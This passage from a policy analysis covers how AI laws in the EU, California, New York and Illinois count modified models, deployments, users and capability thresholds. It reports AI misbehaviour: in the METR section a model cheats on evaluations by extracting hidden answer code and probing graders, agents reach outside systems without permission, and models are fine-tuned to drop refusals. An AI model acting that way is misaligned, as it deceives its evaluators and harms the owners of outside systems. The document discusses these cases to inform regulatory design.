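| 10^27 | 3.3×10^26 | 3×10^25 |

The two rules set similar thresholds for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, since 3×10^25 is about 30% of that total. The gap widens as models grow. In the EU, a company could use 3×10^26 operations to modify a model that took 10^27 to train and still be below the one-third threshold. That is 30 times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk when a company trains a model from scratch. The fixed amount avoids this, and the modifier does not need to know the original's exact total. But it would also count a modified version of the 10^27 model as new if the modification added only 3% to the computation, which might change the model very little.

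Current laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statutes do not define "substantially modified" or set a numerical threshold for it. Instead, each large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

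A developer can use a test that suits its own models, such as a jump in dangerous capabilities, and change it as methods improve. But two developers can make the same change to similar models and reach different conclusions about whether the result is a new model, and neither has broken the law if it followed its framework. A developer also has an incentive to write loose criteria, though it has to publish them, and California requires it to justify any material change to the framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantially modified versions, but without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what test they apply.

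These provisions mostly concern a developer's own updates. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer in California or New York unless it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. B and C are far below that threshold, even if the original is a frontier model.

### Judging the change by behaviour

A small amount of compute can change a model greatly. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which minimal fine-tuning made a model's behaviour worse in unexpected ways. A modifier could also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less than a third of the original's compute. Hacker and Holweg would therefore keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it failed either test, unless it had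 extensive evidence that the change was harmless.

Hacker and Holweg's scan would also cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make anyone a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. This covers more of the real risk but gives businesses less certainty. Every business that customises a model would have to decide whether a foreseeable harm is "major", whereas most can apply the compute test in a minute. The scan would also hold whoever modifies a model responsible for dangers that arise from the surrounding system, even though Hacker and Holweg would mostly leave those dangers to other rules.

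Another possibility is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes scoring the original and modified models on four broad areas of cognitive ability and adding up the absolute differences. The modified model could count as new if the total exceeded a set threshold. The study does not suggest a number, because it treats that as a policy choice.

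Their measure handles successive modifiers better than the one-third test does. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. B raises the score of A's model by 0.4 in one area, and C then raises the score of B's model by 0.4 in another. B's model differs from A's by 0.4 and C's differs from A's by 0.8, so only C's model is new. If the measure used only the largest change in any area, both models would differ from A's by 0.4 and neither would count as new. The differences add up as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones.

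However, ability scores would miss the model that has learned to stop refusing, since its abilities have not changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scores for a model's tendencies but leave this for future work. They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, which detects narrower changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions. All of these tests require a finished model, so a company could not know before starting work whether it would become a provider.

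### Version, family or pre-training run

Anthropic's Claude models show how the choice of unit affects reporting. In June 2026 Anthropic published one safety document, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, for two models. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). Counting each version gives three models, while counting by family may give only one. If the unit is the pre-training run, the number can't be determined from the names, because a company can give a new version number to an old run with more training or to an entirely new run. Under the EU's guidelines, Fable 5.1 would be part of an existing model if it came from an old run and a new model if it came from a new one. In California, Anthropic's own framework determines whether a version built on an existing model needs a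 new transparency report.

People use a single version of a model, and it is the only one of these units that a tester can examine. But developers may update a model every few weeks, and a full assessment of each update would mostly repeat the last one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, reduces this repetition by letting a company that has signed it treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. This is allowed only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The company then does not need independent outside evaluators for the new model.

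This comparison does not depend on whether a model was built from the reference model, so a small model from a new pre-training run can qualify, while a more capable update of the reference model may not. Developers usually release updates because they are more capable, so the concession probably helps most with smaller models and minor fixes.

A model family would work badly as the unit for a compute threshold, because no law defines a family and a company could enlarge or divide one by renaming its products. A family may also contain a large model and small ones distilled from it. The guidelines don't count the large model's training compute toward a distilled model's total, which makes sense only if the two are separate models. Hacker and Holweg also regard a distilled model as generally new. A family is a convenient unit for documents that hardly vary between models, such as a copyright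 policy, which the EU already lets a provider write once for all its models.

The pre-training run is harder to manipulate because it is expensive and leaves records. It is also an obvious point from which to start counting cumulative compute. Its weakness is that pre-training accounts for less of the finished model than it used to. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds of the compute used in pre-training, or twice the proportion that would make an outside modifier a provider. Because OpenAI did the later training itself, that training would not create a new model under the EU's guidelines.

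The guidelines are also unclear about how to count compute when several versions branch off from one run. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 0.90×10^25 operations, then uses 0.07×10^25 to make a coding version and, starting again from the same base, 0.06×10^25 to make a medical version. Counted separately, the versions total 0.97×10^25 and 0.96×10^25, and neither needs a notification, but counted as one model they total 1.03×10^25, which does. The guidelines' general rule favours separate totals, since the coding work adds nothing to the medical version's abilities. But their definition of a model favours a single total, because both versions belong to the same lifecycle, so a cautious provider would notify.

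Statistical agencies face a similar question when they decide whether a changed business is still the same business, and they use different units for different purposes. AI rules could also use different units, counting compute by pre-training run and recording tests by version. The EU is already fairly close to this, since its risk duties continue after each update. But it does not require providers to report how much computation each new version added. With that information, the Commission could see when a model had changed by more than a third under the same provider.

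## What counts as a deployment

A developer can train a model, test it and use it for months before anyone else has access. Some reporting duties apply throughout that time, while others start only when the developer supplies the model to other people. California, New York and Illinois call that step deployment, and the EU calls it placing on the market. Both terms cover an ordinary commercial launch, but they differ in how they treat free distribution and use inside a company.

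### Two legal definitions

In the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. California's definition, in the text from Counsel Stack, has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's version also exempts access for "researching" the model.

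Providing a model to one customer is enough to count as a deployment, whether or not the customer pays. The laws do not define "third party", which leaves some doubt about whether sharing a model within a corporate group counts. Suppose a laboratory gives its model to its parent company, whose insurance business uses it to assess claims. The parent is a separate legal person, so it is a third party in the ordinary sense, and this is a deployment. But the same laws combine the two companies' revenue, so the group could argue that no outsider has received the model.

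The exception for evaluation depends on the "primary purpose" of the access. A security firm that spends two weeks trying to break the model clearly qualifies. It is harder to classify a preview in which 50 companies use the model in their daily work for three months and report its faults. The developer would call this an evaluation, but the companies mostly want to get their work done, and the statutes do not specify whose purpose counts.

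In the EU, placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples, and eight of them are ways of getting a model to people outside the company:

- a software library or package
- an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model
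- a public repository from which people can download the model
- a physical copy
- a cloud computing service
- a copy on a customer's own machines
- a chatbot on a website
- a mobile app

The ninth example is use in a company's internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the Union. This is the clearest difference from the state laws. If a bank uses its own model only to decide loan applications in Germany, no third party has access to the model, so the bank has not deployed it under the state laws. But the decisions affect the applicants' rights, so the Commission would treat the model as on the market.

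It is less clear whether an unreleased model counts as deployed when an AI company has it write most of the code for the company's chatbot. Customers never use that model, but the company might struggle to maintain the chatbot without it, which could make the model "essential". The internal-use example also fits the Act's definition poorly, since a company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone. The Act's preamble supports the Commission's reading, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

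| Use of a frontier model | Deployed under the state laws? | Placed on the market in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm tests it for the developer | no | probably not |
| The developer sells access in the United States only | yes | not unless someone builds it into a product for the EU |
| A charity gives the weights away, outside any commercial activity | yes | probably not |
| A bank uses its own model to decide loan applications in Germany | no | yes |
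| A laboratory uses it only for its own experiments | no | no |

A model can be placed on the EU market only once. If a developer launches a chatbot in March and publishes the model's weights in September, the model was placed on the market in March. If the weights are unchanged, the September release probably doesn't need a new transparency report under the state laws either. Yet publishing the weights may well add more risk than the launch did, because anyone can then train the model to drop its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. The EU guidelines partly address this by suggesting that providers of systemic-risk models carry out fuller risk assessments before key decisions.

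### Duties before and after release

| Stage | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training | incident reports; disclosure statement from large developers | notification if the provider expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP; risk assessment for those models |
| Internal use | incident reports; regular risk summaries from large developers | no separate duty, unless the use counts as placing on the market |
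| Release | transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content |

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the state agree on another reasonable schedule. California's law has a similar requirement. The New York and Illinois laws exempt these summaries from public disclosure, so outsiders will learn what they contain only if the state or the developer publishes information about them.

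Each developer sends four summaries a year, however many internal models it has, and doesn't have to report how many employees or automated agents use them. The summaries need to cover only assessments that the developer has made. A large developer can't simply avoid making any, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must comply with that framework. The framework must also cover the review that precedes a decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the laws leave the developer to decide what counts as extensive.

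The EU is less clear about the period before release. The European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run. But a company with no plans to market a model is not its provider, and according to the Commission's FAQ, the notification duty applies to models "to be placed on the EU market". Orrick points out that the AI Office was supposed to clarify which duties apply during development, but the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

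In 2026, leading developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had reached external systems without permission during testing or training. A duty that starts when a model is released doesn't apply to agents running on unreleased models.

Incident reporting starts earlier but might not cover these cases either. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test, causing $2 million in damage and injuring nobody. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. The developer would therefore have to report the break-in only if it met the conditions for incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

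A stricter rule could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if the model has not been released and the intrusion does no damage. This would produce more reports of minor events, but a regulator could learn about a weakness before it caused serious harm.

### Six ways to count the same release

None of these laws requires a developer to report how many deployments it has, and a law that did would first have to define what counts as one. For example, a developer might offer one model in the EU through a chatbot, an API, two cloud resellers and downloadable weights. The figures below are hypothetical and cover only use in the EU. A running copy is a set of chips with the model loaded, ready to answer requests.

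| Channel | Customers | Running copies | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 million people | 1,200 | 600 billion |
| API | 7,000 businesses | 600 | 300 billion |
| Reseller A | 3,000 businesses | 120 | 60 billion |
| Reseller B | 2,000 businesses | 80 | 40 billion |
| Downloadable weights | unknown, after 200,000 downloads | unknown | unknown |

The size of the release depends on the unit:

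| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Product | 3, because the API and the resellers offer the same service |
| Channel | 5 |
| Customer | 30 million people and up to 12,000 businesses, excluding downloads |
| Running copy | 2,000, excluding downloads |
| Inference compute | 2×10^23 operations a day, excluding downloads |

Inference compute is the number of operations a model performs when people use it, as opposed to when its developer trains it. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, the total for the hosted channels is

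2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2×10^23 operations a day.

At that rate, inference takes 50 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for training. This total is a poor measure of the model's abilities, because answering questions does not change the weights. Inference compute measures how much work the model does, which could help a regulator estimate how much society depends on it. However, the total would halve if the developer switched to a model half the size, even if people used it just as much.

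The number of running copies is most useful when the concern is autonomous agents, since more copies can do more work at once. But the number changes with the time of day and with engineering choices. A single copy can serve hundreds of people simultaneously, and a developer could halve the count by running each copy on twice as many chips. A rule based on this count would have to specify whether to use the average, the peak or the number on a given date.

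Counting channels shows how much control the developer has kept. The developer can change or withdraw the model in its own chatbot and API. It may need a reseller's cooperation to do this in a cloud service, and it cannot change or withdraw weights that others have downloaded. A regulator would therefore probably learn more from a list of channels than from the number five.

The number of products is the easiest count to dispute. If 4,000 API customers have built the model into their own software, there are 4,003 products. The AI Act treats those products as AI systems, each with its own provider, while the model's provider keeps its duties for the model.

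None of the last three units in the table counts downloads. A developer can count them but can't measure the use that follows, and one download may lead to no use at all or to a service with millions of users. Some licences require anyone whose monthly users exceed a certain number to obtain a further licence, which gives the developer some information about use. But the Commission's guidelines don't treat such a licence as free and open-source, so a developer that uses one loses the AI Act's exemptions for open models.

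### Ten thousand business users

The AI Act already has a rule that depends on counting customers. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include measures of the model itself and the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no cut-off. A model is presumed to have a high market impact when its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Reaching that number does not by itself impose the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission must still designate the model.

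The annex does not define a registered business user. This matters in the example if 2,500 of the businesses have two accounts each, for instance one with the API and one with a reseller.

| Counting method | Total | At least 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own business customers | 7,000 | no |
| Different businesses across the API and both resellers | 9,500 | no |
| All business accounts | 12,000 | yes |

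The middle total fits the wording best, because a business with two accounts is still one business user, and the developer has made the model available to the resellers' customers too. But it is the hardest to calculate, because the developer and the resellers would need to compare their customer lists. Corporate groups are also difficult to count, since 40 subsidiaries with separate accounts could count as 40 users or one.

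The threshold is also a weak measure of reach. A hospital whose 5,000 doctors use the model counts as one business user, and so does a company that has built it into an app for 20 million people. A model available only as downloadable weights might have no registered business users, even if many companies run it.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, or "active recipients", which applies to online platforms and search engines. According to Pinsent Masons, search engines must publish how many active recipients they have at least every six months. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and that ChatGPT had until January 2027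 to comply.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly an AI product can pass such a threshold. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, 8% below the threshold. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the figure a year later at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

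These figures count only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because the chatbot can answer without searching the web. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If so, OpenAI counts the users of one feature but has duties covering much more of the service. This works when the feature alone exceeds the threshold, but a chatbot with 100 million users, of whom 40 million use search, would stay below it.

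Small differences in method matter for services near the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, estimated its average at 46.6 million users, according to Search Engine Journal. An estimate 4% lower would have put it below 45 million. A service doesn't gain or lose the duties with each report, though, because the Commission can revoke a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million for a whole year.

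### What the courts decided about counting

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed which of its users counted. It sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and only the sales by other companies make it an online platform under the Act. The Commission counted all of Zalando's roughly 83 million users. Zalando estimated about 30 million, based on the value of its partner companies' sales, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*.

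The EU's General Court rejected Zalando's challenge in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). According to RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando’s VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act*, the main reason was that the shop displayed third-party goods alongside Zalando's own and nobody could identify which users had seen only Zalando's, so all users counted. eucrim's case summary adds that an "active user" includes anyone exposed to third-party content, even if they buy nothing.

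A chatbot that uses several models would raise the same problem. Suppose it sends 30% of questions to a large model and the rest to a small one, choosing at random, and each user asks 20 questions a month. The developer might claim that 30% of users count as users of the large model. But the chance that a given user's questions all go to the small model is

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008,

so about 99.9% of users reach the large model at least once. As with Zalando's sales, a share of activity is a poor guide to the share of people exposed to it. If the developer kept no record of which model answered each question, a court that followed the Zalando ruling would probably count everyone.

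The method of counting also matters when fees depend on the number of users. The European Commission charges designated services for supervising them, in proportion to their number of users. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of this supervision at €42.56 million in 2025. Because the services share this cost, one service's counting method can change another's fee. If two services with 100 million and 50 million users share a cost of €30 million in simple proportion, they pay €20 million and €10 million. If the larger one removes duplicate accounts and reports 75 million users, it pays €18 million and the other pays €12 million.

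For the 2023 fees, the Commission applied a common method to data from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It did not rely on the platforms' own figures because their methods, data sources and precision differed and some platforms claimed confidentiality. TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the figures that providers report, which led to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

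The court agreed that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, partly because each platform's fee depends on its size relative to the others. But it held that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing whether the Commission is designating a service or charging it a fee. The Commission had attached its method to the individual fee decisions. The court required it to adopt the method in a delegated act, a more formal procedure in which the Commission consults national experts and the Parliament and Council can object.

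SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* reports that the General Court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram but temporarily kept their effects in place. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists new actions by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, whose objections include the use of group-wide profits and the user figures.

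The Digital Services Act let the Commission set a method for counting users for designations by delegated act, but did not require it to. In March 2025, almost two years after the first designations, Euronews reported that the Commission still had not publicly explained exactly how it calculated user numbers (Kroet, 2025). The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users could cause similar disputes, since it has no counting method either.

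New York could face a similar fee dispute. Its act requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The clause doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, on the number of frontier models or on how widely people use them. A developer with one popular model would prefer a different basis from a developer with five models that few people use.

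## Defining capability thresholds that can be tested

Training compute and user numbers are indirect measures of the dangers that concern lawmakers. A capability threshold is more direct, because the reporting duty begins when a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a protected computer network. The drawback is that capability has to be measured by experiment, and two people who test the same model can get very different scores without either making a mistake. Their compute totals for the model should be similar if they agree on which operations count.

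### The parts of a capability test

Suppose a law required a report on any model that "can break into a well-defended company network". Nobody could apply it without settling seven further details, for example like this:

| Part | A hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | final weights, with safeguards switched off |
| Tools and software | anything the developer offers its customers |
| Effort | highest reasoning setting, up to $50,000 in total |
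| Task set | 40 unpublished test networks |
| Pass mark | success on at least 20 of them |
| Attempts | up to 10 on each network |
| Tester | a government laboratory |

It matters which version of a model is tested, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A test of the released version partly measures how well those refusals work, but they offer no protection once somebody steals the weights and trains the model to comply.

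The number of attempts can decide the result by itself. If a model breaks into any given network in 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

assuming that the attempts are independent. It would therefore break into about 16 of the 40 networks and stay below the pass mark. With 20 attempts the chance rises to 64%, and the model would break into about 26 networks and pass. With a single attempt it would manage about two. A real attacker can usually try again, so a rule about hacking should allow many attempts, whereas a rule about medical advice might allow only one.

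When the task set is small, the result depends partly on luck. A model that would succeed on 45% of all such networks has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 out of 40. If the test used 400 networks and required 200 successes, the chance would fall to about one in 40. But building 400 realistic networks is expensive, so a rule may have to specify how to treat results close to the threshold.

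### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports two sets of scores for the same model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

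| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

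With a pass mark of 60%, Astra passes at every setting in the Provider Adapter harness but only at the highest setting in the Standard one. A law that specified the games and the pass mark but not the harness would let a developer choose the harness that gives the result it wants.

Raising the effort setting also does not always raise the score or the cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, and the run at maximum effort cost the least of the six. A $30,000 spending cap meant to keep the test modest would therefore exclude every setting except the one with the best score. It is safer to require tests at several settings and use the highest result.

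In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Which harness a rule should use depends on the type of threshold. A test of whether a model can do something dangerous at all should use the best tools available, because a low score shows only that the model failed with the tools it had. A test of whether one model matches another should use the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness,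 the Standard one.

The same mistake in a legal test could leave out the model with the highest score. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 90% of the highest score on record. If that score is Astra's 99.9%, the threshold is about 89.9%, and Astra's own score in the Standard harness falls below it.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI can run.

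Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The last two columns apply hypothetical thresholds of one working day and one working week.

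| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Above 8 hours? | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | yes | no |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes | yes |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range | yes | yes |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the answers for the 8-hour threshold are less certain than they look, because the first interval begins at 5 hours. A law setting such a threshold would need to specify whether the central estimate must exceed it or only the upper end of the interval. If only the upper end had to exceed the threshold, Sol's lowest estimate would also pass one of 30 hours.

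How to score cheating depends on what the rule is for. A model that steals the answer key has not shown that it can write the software the task required, so a rule about automated research should probably count the attempt as a failure. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is a form of hacking, so a rule about cyber capabilities that counted it as a failure would discard some of the best evidence of those capabilities.

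The report also shows that such tests depend heavily on the tester's access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

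### The EU's moving level

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve.

A model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, its training data and the tools they expect it to use. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model took 1.2×10^25 FLOP has a better chance than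 one whose model took 1.2×10^26.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and stop only if it tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. This gives providers little reason to contest the presumption just to gain time. A provider can also argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, but it cannot cite safeguards as the reason, because the Commission treats them as a way to meet the duties.

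The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which can be months before release. Suppose a provider notifies in January, before its training run starts, and forecasts a score of 72 on a scale where the best existing model has 70. If the best score has risen to 85 when the provider releases the model in December, the model was among the most advanced by January's standard but is well behind at release. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months, but the guidelines set out no equivalent request for models covered by the compute presumption.

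The definition also leaves open how close to the top a model must be. Suppose the five best models score 90, 84, 82, 75 and 70.

| Reading of "most advanced" | Line | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| the single best model | 90 | 1 |
| within 10% of the best | 81 | 3 |
| the best five | 70 | 5 |

*A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests how to construct such a scale. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that combines many benchmark scores into one or a few numbers per model, weighting the scores to best account for the differences between models. This reduces the influence of any single benchmark, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the ranking, and somebody still has to set the threshold. A general score could also miss a model that is mediocre overall but exceptional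 at biology.

The Commission can add benchmarks to the Act's criteria through a delegated act. Without such an act, the guidelines recognise only compute-based reasons to notify. If a distilled model has high-impact capabilities but falls below the compute threshold, its provider could therefore have the duties that go with those capabilities but no duty to notify.

### Levels that developers set for themselves

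The laws in California, New York and Illinois let large frontier developers set their own capability thresholds. Each developer must describe in its published safety framework the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophe in terms of deaths and financial damage, but they do not specify how capable a model must be to make one likely.

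OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of several types of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none of them as High in AI self-improvement. A developer can treat a model as High and apply the safeguards for that level as a precaution, without having shown that the model reached it. An outsider who sees only the classification cannot tell whether it reflects a precaution or a demonstrated capability.

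The definitions are hard for outsiders to apply. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. The speed threshold is numerical, but only OpenAI has the dates needed to check it, and OpenAI also decides what counts as a generation.

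METR's report on Sol is a rare case of an outsider applying one of these levels. METR concluded that the model did not meet the Critical level for self-improvement. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider with less access could not have based it on the same evidence.

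When companies set their own capability levels, the people who write them know the models best and can revise the levels faster than a legislature can. Publishing the levels also lets outsiders compare them across companies. But a company can usually reduce its own work by setting a higher level.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government instead set a common scale of hazard levels, modelled on its categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. AI hazard levels are harder to assign than biosafety levels, though, because biologists know what a given virus does, while a model's abilities can change with its harness.

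### A classified level

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a secret threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination in consultation with other officials.

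The agencies had to design a formally voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-clearance.

The public therefore knows what kind of ability counts but not how much of it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra for review, but neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the results. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

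Officials and advisers have hinted at which models the review covers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review covers only top-tier American products and exempts cheaper ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that it should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and leave out incremental versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

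A definition of a step-change must specify which earlier version a new one is compared with. Suppose a developer releases four versions that score 50, 58, 66 and 74 on a cyber test, the government has reviewed the first, and a gain of 15 points counts as a step-change. If officials compare each version with the one before, the gain is always 8 points and they never review another. If they compare each version with the last one they reviewed, the third has gained 16 points and is covered. The second method is better because it stops a developer from making a large gain in small steps without another review.

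Secrecy is useful because a published cyber test would tell attackers what the government can detect and let developers train their models on it. But the order also lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outsider can catch an error. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models before cleared officials make the final decision.

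De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public screen before the secret test. Export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes limits on encryption strength and chip performance but keeps its own assessment methods classified. Under this proposal, a developer would know from a compute or capability figure whether to expect a review, without seeing the test. This seems the most practical fix, since it reveals almost nothing about the test.

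The lack of a public threshold matters more because the framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, notes that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, removing them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is an advocacy group that criticizes the administration, but OpenAI publicly confirmed the request.

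The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before they first deploy a covered model or deploy a substantially modified one. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill also leaves the hardest definition, that of a covered model, to later Commerce Department regulations.

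### Fixed levels and moving levels

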